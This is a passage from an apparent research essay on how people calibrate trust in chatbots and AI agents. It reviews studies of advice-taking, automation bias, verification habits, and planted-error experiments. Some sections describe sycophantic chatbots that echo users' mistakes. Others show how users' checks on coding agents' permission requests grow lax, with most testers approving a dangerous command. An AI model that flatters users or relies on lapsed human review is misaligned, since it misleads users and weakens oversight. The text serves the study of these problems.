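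Goldman thought that experts' track records might be a novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes judge a track record without any expertise, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert could have made. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can see whether it happens on the day predicted. Users test some of a chatbot's answers the same way, when they find out whether its directions led to the right platform or its recipe worked.

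A short record doesn't show much, however. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that her chatbot is right on 98% of questions of some kind or on only 85%. After ten correct answers in a row, the probability that she has the better chatbot is

0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.85¹⁰) ≈ 81%

After thirty it is about 99%. She can tell a good source from a mediocre one without checking every answer, but a few good cups of espresso aren't enough, since they could be luck.

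### Where the thermometer comparison breaks down

You can test a thermometer with two readings, one in melting ice and one in boiling water. If it is right at 0°C and 100°C, it will probably be about right at 50°C, because the liquid in the tube expands smoothly as it warms. A chatbot's answers have no comparable connection, so naming the capital of France correctly is little evidence that it will give the right number of elevator operators in 1980. Its errors can also be of any size, while a slightly faulty thermometer usually gives a slightly wrong temperature.

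A system can therefore be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnoses. Even if some of the mismatch may reflect differences in medical practice rather than errors, the system's American record was a poor guide to how useful it would be elsewhere.

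The user could spot-check each topic separately, but she would need more checks to reach the same confidence. Suppose her thirty correct answers were spread evenly over five topics, and the chatbot's performance on one topic doesn't predict its performance on the others. She then has six correct answers on each topic, and the probability that it is the better kind of chatbot on any one of them is only 70%, compared with 99% when all thirty answers came from the same topic. She also has to guess where one topic ends and the next begins, and she may guess wrong.

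A chatbot may also answer differently if the user mentions her own opinion, whereas a thermometer gives the same reading whatever its owner hopes to see. A record of accurate answers to neutral questions therefore doesn't justify relying on a chatbot's answers to leading ones. The user can partly avoid this problem by leaving her opinion out. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) argues that makers could also take over some of the responsibility, for example by having the chatbot recognise when another tool would suit the task better, such as formal verification for a mathematical proof.

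Goldman's reliable espresso machine makes a good espresso likely tomorrow only if you can still use it. A chatbot's maker can replace the system overnight, as OpenAI did with the free version of ChatGPT in October, and the user's past experience is then with the old system. Nguyen raises this worry about Google Search, whose basic workings might change without its users knowing.

Published evaluations are most useful when a model changes, because testers can link their scores to a particular version. OpenAI's own tests showed that the model made more errors after the October update, which a user would have needed many new checks to notice. But the results help only people who hear about them, and the test questions may differ from the ones those people ask. Anthropic has written that trust in an AI should be sensitive to how reliable it is, but it is difficult for users to adjust their trust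 when they don't know that the model has changed.

A track record is also useless to someone who never learns which answers were wrong. If a chatbot gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong and the user discovers only one of the errors, she will think it was right 99% of the time. The answers she tests in daily life are an unrepresentative sample, because she will discover a wrong train platform within minutes but may never discover a wrong census figure. She can correct for this by checking some answers at random, including ones she has no reason to doubt.

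Finally, a chatbot faces no penalty for a wrong answer, whereas a doctor who gives bad advice can lose her patients and her licence. That risk gives her a reason to be careful and her patients a reason to believe her. People rely on thermometers, which face no penalty either, because they can test them. A speaker's reputation matters most when the hearer can't test what she says, so the lack of a reputation to lose is a serious problem for chatbots mainly on questions where users have no usable record of their accuracy.

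On those questions, the makers' accountability might replace the chatbot's. Nguyen cites Sanford Goldberg's view that people hold designers to account when the things they designed fail. Nguyen doubts this covers everything, because makers no longer understand some of their systems, and because a climber with an old rope needs to know whether that rope will hold, whatever the manufacturer intended. Makers who must answer for errors have a reason to prevent them, which should raise reliability over time. So far, though, makers tell users in their notices to check the answers, and courts have punished the lawyers who filed invented cases.

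*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) places accountability in the practice around the model. It compares a clinician who gets only answers from an ordinary chatbot with one who uses the same model inside a larger system. That system looks up passages in an accredited guideline, separates them from the model's own text and shows where sources conflict. The clinician must verify and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. This makes her accountable for every statement, but only by bringing back the check that premise 2 demands. However, the check should take her much less time than looking up the answer herself, because the guideline passage is already on the screen.

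## How people adjust their reliance on AI advice

Someone who relies on a chatbot because of its track record has to adjust that reliance as the record grows. Psychologists were studying how people do this with human advisers long before chatbots existed, often with judge-advisor experiments. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice measures how far the judge moved towards the adviser:

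weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a judge guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, the adviser says 200, and the judge settles on 150. The weight of advice is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5. It would be 0 if he had kept his first guess and 1 if he had adopted the adviser's.

How much weight advice deserves depends on how accurate each person is. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

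*s*ⱼ² / (*s*ⱼ² + *s*ₐ²)

where *s*ⱼ and *s*ₐ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the judge's and the adviser's errors. For two equally good guessers it is 0.5. If the judge is typically off by 20 and the adviser by 10, it is 0.8, and the final estimate will typically be off by about 9. A judge who simply copied this adviser would be off by 10, and one who gave the advice a weight of 0.3 would be off by about 14.

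In experiments with human advisers, people commonly move only about 30% of the way from their first guess toward the advice, so their final answers are often less accurate than if they had moved further. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. People tend to give more weight to advice they have asked for, and chatbot users have usually asked for the answers they get.

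An average weight can hide differences between individuals. If half the judges ignore the advice and the other half adopt it in full, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway toward it. The measure also requires an initial answer, as Schemmer's ratios do, and chatbot users often don't have one. They may adopt the chatbot's answer in full because they have nothing to compare it with.

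### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people often abandon a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first experiment, participants and a statistical model used the same application data to forecast how well MBA students had done. Some participants first saw a series of the model's forecasts alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. About two thirds of those who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Yet the model was more accurate than the participants, and many of those who rejected it had seen that its forecasts were better than their own.

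Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice. The average weight of advice was about 0.45 among those told that the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told that it came from people.

The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make any errors, and most of Dietvorst's also preferred the model until they had watched it work. The alternatives also differed, since Dietvorst's participants chose between the model and their own judgment, while Logg's received advice from either an algorithm or strangers. The preference for the algorithm shrank when Logg and colleagues had people choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals,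 who make forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as dating advice, than for tasks that seem objective, such as financial advice. In a 2018 follow-up to their earlier work, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

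Chatbot users can reword a question, object to the answer or edit it, which is the kind of control that made people more willing to use an algorithm. But errors can put users off only if they notice them, so they may keep relying on a chatbot they would abandon if they saw how often it was wrong.

### What people learn from an error

Losing trust quickly after an error isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose again that a user thinks it equally likely that her chatbot is right 98% or 85% of the time. One right answer raises the probability that she has the better chatbot only from 50% to 54%, but one wrong answer lowers it to 12%. She would then need 15 right answers in a row to get back to 50%. So it can be rational to regain trust slowly, even when most answers are right. Many participants in Dietvorst's experiment erred because they switched to a worse forecaster, even after seeing that their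 own errors were larger.

The order in which people see a chatbot's right and wrong answers can affect how much they trust it, even though the same answers are equal evidence in any order if the chatbot hasn't changed. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), Mahsan Nourani and colleagues had people review the outputs of an image classifier that made its errors either early or late. Among participants who knew the subject, those who saw the errors early continued to trust the system less. Novices relied on it too much because they lacked the knowledge to spot the errors.

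Confident errors are especially damaging. Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues studied them with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) and found that even a few answers with misleading confidence scores reduced people's trust and performance, which both recovered very slowly. The loss of trust has a sensible basis, since a confident error is evidence against both the system's answers and its confidence scores.

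People also consider the difficulty of the task. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier work by Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that people judged a model less accurate when it failed at tasks described as easy than when it failed at tasks described as difficult or impossible. Judging human advisers this way makes sense, because someone who can't add probably can't do calculus either, but a language model may fail at something easy and still succeed at something much harder.

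### Agreement in place of feedback

When people never learn which answers were right, they can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Suppose a user answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly. An adviser who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of hers, will agree with her on 74% of questions (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). One who is right 60% of the time will agree with her on 56%. She can therefore pick out the better adviser without being told any of the answers.

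But a chatbot that always repeats her opinion looks better than both because it always agrees with her, even though it is right only 80% of the time. On a subject where she is right only half the time, any independent adviser will agree with her on half the questions, however accurate it is, so agreement is least useful for judging advisers on the subjects where she most needs advice.

Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung tested this kind of learning in *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021). Participants made visual judgments with advice from simulated advisers. When the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' own, people could tell better advice from worse even without feedback, but when the errors were correlated, the lack of feedback distorted their trust. A sycophantic chatbot creates such a correlation by repeating its user's mistakes.

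People can also judge an answer by how plausible it sounds instead of by feedback on whether it was right. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were confident even when their accuracy was low. Several called the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

### From one answer to the next

A user who has seen a chatbot answer one question has to judge how well it will answer others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people make this judgment the human generalization function. The researchers drew 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. A participant first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question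 and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments.

People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. To study the rest, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise. Its average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People therefore respond more to errors, as they should when a source is usually right. The predictions also made intuitive sense. For example, the model predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change expectations about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change expectations about arithmetic.

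Models' abilities don't follow this logic. One of the models, Llama-2 70B, correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked which positions players had swapped in one football puzzle but failed at a nearly identical one. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

A better model can therefore give its user worse results on average. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user sees this and asks it 100 arithmetic questions. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics and asks it 100 questions on each of the three subjects. The first user gets only right answers, while a third of the second user's answers are wrong.

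To measure this, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. Let *y* be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the probability that people give to its being right. The score for a question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The first term rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A larger *α* makes errors count for more. An *α* of 1 suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an *α* of 99 suits someone who requires 99%. GPT-4's average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was the highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at 99% (0.379). The small model Alpaca scored 0.392 at 99%.

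Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly. But the difference is small at the 99% threshold, where the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions the models would fail. The score also doesn't account for GPT-4 failing fewer questions. The models are old, the expectations are BERT's estimates, and each participant saw only one answer before judging another, while a regular user sees hundreds.

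More experience may not be enough, however. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary, so their trust had poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms. They also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own.

### Who checks a chatbot's answers

*The Decision to Verify*, an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, recorded what people did when they were given a chatbot's answer and could check it online. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. For every participant, three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. The wrong answers were plausible. For the forest question, the wrong answer was French Guiana, which is a French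 territory and not a country, instead of Suriname. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a Google search or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Most people checked either all of the chatbot's answers or none of them. On ordinary websites, 82 participants looked something up for all six questions and 63 for none. If follow-up messages to the chatbot are counted too, only 13% never consulted anything. About 59% never visited another AI source, such as a second chatbot or a search engine's AI summary. People were almost equally likely to look for more information whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong, and the particular question made almost no difference either.

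This pattern can be rational. Deming's all-or-nothing rule applies to items that look alike, as these answers did. Participants also had little money at stake. A right answer earned them £0.10, so even a perfect check of an answer with a 50% chance of being wrong was worth at most £0.05 on average, or about 14 seconds of work at the study's pay rate of £12.50 an hour. Participants who never checked may have been right that it wasn't worth their time, and those who always checked may have cared about being right.

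Trust was the best predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites or AI sources and more likely to check the chatbot against itself by sending it another message. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to visit an ordinary website. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing attitudes drive the decision to verify. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire at the end, after some had found errors in the chatbot's answers, so checking may have lowered their trust. They also rated each question's difficulty after answering it, when they might have found a source that contradicted the chatbot.

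Knowing more about AI didn't make people check answers more, but participants who were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they judged what they found more critically. By contrast, participants who felt familiar with the topic were less often right when the chatbot was wrong, though they were more often right when it was right.

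About half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm style had no detectable effect on checking, but the odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were 2.1 times as high. The estimate for right answers was nearly as large, at 1.9 times the odds, but Yazan and colleagues emphasise wrong answers because the effect on right ones fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

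Yazan and colleagues suggest using AI sources for verification because visits to them predicted accuracy and web searches didn't. But in the same study, participants were no more accurate on questions where they visited more AI sources than usual, so people who consult AI sources may be more accurate anyway. The researchers also detected the link with accuracy only when the chatbot's answer was right, though a check could have helped most when it was wrong. They had written most of the questions to exploit mistakes that chatbots commonly make, so a second AI may well have made the same mistakes.

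Six questions can't show how checking changes over months of use. People who agree to install a tracking extension may also be unusual, since many left the survey after seeing that it was required.

### Experienced users of coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands, have records of how supervision changes with experience. Early in 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asked by default for permission before each action. Users could switch to automatic approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it was working. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions became more frequent too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among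 experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic reports a similar trend among its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which is consistent with calibrated trust.

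The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful monitoring than they seem. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission and so has less need to interrupt it. Users supplied corrections or missing technical context in only about a third of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. The comparison also covers only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

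In independent data, programmers often challenged their AI coding agents. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work.

Users were less demanding when the agent wrote nearly all the code, which is known as vibe coding. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions to over 50% in eight months. In these sessions, 65% of the lines the agent wrote ended up in the user's saved code, compared with 56% when the user and agent wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. Vibe-coded changes introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per saved line as jointly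 written ones, which suggests less scrutiny. However, the two kinds of session may have involved different projects, and an automatic scanner counted the vulnerabilities.

### Calibration or complacency

Users who check AI answers less may have learned that errors are rare or harmless, which is good calibration, or they may have grown complacent and would also miss the errors that matter. In a 2025 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, less checking did no visible harm. People who used ChatGPT for a practical search task visited fewer websites than those who used Google and performed no worse.

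A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users have stopped paying attention or are right to approve most requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission, which may have been right if nearly all the commands were safe. Users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were still paying attention. Reviewing a plan may be a better use of time than reading each command, because the plan affects everything that follows.

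To find out what people miss when they review permission requests, Anthropic had an outside vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The company was promoting an automatic system to replace these requests, so it had an interest in showing that people handle them badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not have harmed their own projects. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were low from the beginning.

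Under signal detection theory, the decline could mean that the testers became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, or that they became readier to approve commands of both kinds. If they approved 97% of harmless commands early on, as Claude Code's users do, and that rate stayed the same, their *d*′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24, which means they became much worse at telling the two apart. If the rate rose to 99.5%, their *d*′ stayed at 0.93 and only their readiness to approve changed. The published results don't give the testers' approval rate for harmless commands, so either explanation could be true. A long run of safe requests is a reason to expect the next one to be safe, but approving a dangerous command would still do just as much harm.

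Suppose reading a request properly takes five seconds and one command in a thousand is dangerous. If a user always recognises the dangerous command, reading every request is worthwhile when missing that command would lose her more than 83 minutes of work. If she catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, the loss would have to be more than ten hours. A user who has stopped paying attention may therefore be right that her checks aren't worth the time, even when careful checks would be.

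## Automation bias and overreliance

Psychologists first studied this kind of inattention in people who supervise machines, such as pilots and power-plant operators. They use two overlapping terms for it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Complacency is monitoring the aid too little, usually because it has worked well so far.

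These habits lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for example by copying a chatbot's wrong figure for Japanese iPhones into a report. They also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. She might sign a contract with a harsh penalty clause, for example, because the chatbot's summary left the clause out.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Advice to check answers can help only with the weak form. A lawyer with the strong form would look up a case, see that the ruling was the opposite of what the chatbot claimed, and still use the chatbot's version.

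### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did the same job with and without a computer's help. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target in a simple flight simulator. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map, which happened 100 times in about 67 minutes of flying.

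Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Skitka and colleagues had warned these students that the aid could make mistakes and told them the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. They could have caught each wrong instruction by checking another part of the same screen. They relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. When asked afterwards, they guessed that it had announced about 81% of events, but it had announced 94%.

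Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented these results as an alarm about modern cockpits, but it left out that the aided students did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. On the 88 events where the aid was right, it gained them about 11 correct responses, and on the other 12 it lost them about 6. If people had gone on behaving the same way, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about 20% of events. (This counts every event equally, and a real pilot would rather miss a point on the map than an engine fire.)

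Professional pilots make such errors too. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire to look for. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the computer's message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

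### Attention and fading skills

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both automation bias and complacency by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to whatever seems to be going well. If an automated aid works, she checks the gauges less often. When nothing bad happens, she checks them even less, so her attention is elsewhere when the aid fails.

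This account fits the finding that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, as the joystick task did for the students. It also fits the finding that people catch more failures when an aid's reliability varies than when it stays constant, because a consistent aid gives them no reason to check. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and practice doesn't eliminate it. Checking may not be enough either, because people can look straight at a gauge that contradicts the aid without taking it in.

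In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that when a machine runs a process, the operator's remaining job is to monitor it and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires understanding, but skills deteriorate over time when people don't use them. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post that applies this to people who check language models, quotes her conclusion that a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one".

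Medicine provides some evidence that this happens with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop.

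Fading skill also distorts the calculation behind the checking argument. As a user gets out of practice, she takes longer to find answers without the chatbot (*c*), so the chatbot seems to save her more time, but she also gets worse at noticing when it is wrong.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report something.

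Signal detection theory shows that even a careful checker would miss a larger share of errors as they became rarer. Suppose a user is good at telling wrong answers from right ones by how suspicious they look, with a *d*′ of 2. To make as few mistakes as possible, she rejects an answer only when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

| Chatbot's error rate | Share of errors she catches | Errors she misses in 1,000 answers |
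|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 79 |
| 10% | 46% | 54 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |

Her skill is the same in every row. But when only 1% of answers are wrong, most answers that look suspicious are correct, so she has good reason to dismiss her suspicions. If she still wanted to catch 84% of the errors, she would have to reject about 157 correct answers along with 8 wrong ones. Rejecting that many could make sense if a missed error did far more harm than a false alarm, as with a drug dose, but few people would put up with it for long.

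As models improve, users will probably miss fewer errors in total but catch a smaller share of those that occur. In this example, a chatbot that makes a tenth as many errors leaves the user with a sixth as many missed ones. A company that relies on users to catch its chatbot's mistakes should expect less protection from them as the model gets better. The testers who approved dangerous commands from Claude Code had the same difficulty, since they had to spot one bad request among dozens of good ones.

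This applies to a user who judges answers by how they look. A decisive check, such as multiplying two factors or reading the statute, works just as well when errors are rare, but a user who hardly ever finds an error has little reason to keep checking.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in *Automation Bias* (2012). They pooled comparable results on software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That is a relative increase, so doctors who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong if given wrong advice.

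In a later experiment, the same three researchers gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios and let them revise their decisions after seeing a computer's advice, some of which was wrong. The doctors switched from a wrong decision to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from right to wrong in 5.2%, so their accuracy rose from about 50% to 58%. As in the flight simulator, people did better with the aid than without it, even though it sometimes misled them.

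In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
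|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced radiologists, a group of only five, were better at resisting wrong suggestions. Nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of their mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

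The closest evidence for language models comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, they put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases they appeared in, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on those cases. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, so general knowledge of the problem was not enough to protect them.

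### Chatbots with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone can check an answer with simple addition, so premise 3 fails badly here.

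In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions, and about two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, each with a short explanation. Participants with access opened the chat on a little over half the questions, and when they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. In the second experiment, people without a time limit distinguished even less between right and wrong advice, following right advice 80.3% of the time and wrong advice 74.6% of the time.

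The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people would have given the tempting wrong answer without it. Accuracy is a better measure. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The last two figures include questions on which people never opened the chatbot. Assuming it made no difference when people left it closed, opening it raised accuracy by about 46 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by about 27 when it was wrong.

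Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because someone who thought about the question and was persuaded by the chatbot's explanation would have given the same wrong answer. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it in the first experiment, but in the second, scores didn't predict how often people followed the chatbot.

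*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, in which participants could decline to answer questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong when participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

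Across the groups not paid for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, while people with access to AI got 9.2%. Some people with access must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those without AI averaged 30 and got 28% right, which is close to perfect calibration on average. Those with AI averaged 76 and got 10% right.

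Financial incentives helped a little in the third of the main experiments, where people won $0.10 for a right answer and lost $0.10 for a wrong one, with a reminder beside every question. People with AI then declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. But based on the averages, they still lost about $0.36 each over the six questions, when they would have lost nothing by writing "I don't know" every time. People without AI lost about $0.03 each.

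### What these experiments can't show

None of these experiments measures how often people are misled in ordinary use, because the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong. It was wrong on 12% of events in the flight simulator, 30% of the mammograms that followed the practice cases, half of Shaw and Nave's questions and nearly all of the film questions. With a chatbot that is usually right, the same habits could raise a user's accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest film question but often answered the others correctly.

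The high rate of planted errors could make overreliance look either more or less common than it is in ordinary use. Planted errors may be more tempting than natural ones, as in Shaw and Nave's questions, where the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people were already inclined to give. But people who meet an error every few minutes also have more reason to be suspicious, so ordinary users may miss a larger share of the errors they meet.

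The film experiments also can't show that people defer to AI more than they would to a person, because no participant received advice from a person. Capraro told IBM's news site Think that people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion, while his participants seemed to hand over the judgment altogether. But many of them probably had no opinion to start from, and someone who doesn't know what vehicle a character drove may well accept a confident answer from a friend too.

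Participants also had little chance to check the answers. They saw an answer and had to decide whether to accept it. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked elsewhere. The experiments show that people are bad at recognising wrong answers on sight, which supports premise 1. They show much less about what happens when a user can compare the answer with a statute or a set of test results.

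### When people and AI do better together

If people could reliably tell right advice from wrong, a person with an AI should do better than either alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

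When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. A person who knows a subject better than the AI is probably also better at noticing its mistakes. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to make a decision, such as classifying an image. It did better when they created something, such as a text, but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

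The review covers experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of its AI systems were not chatbots. Shaw and Nave's results allow the same comparison for a more recent system, a chatbot designed to be right half the time. People alone were right 45.8% of the time, and people with access to the chatbot averaged about 51%. Someone who always knew whether to follow the chatbot or her own judgment would have reached about 73%. In the third experiment, people who received money and immediate feedback got 64.2% right without the chatbot and 63.3% with it. They were already more accurate than the chatbot, and access to it did not improve their results.

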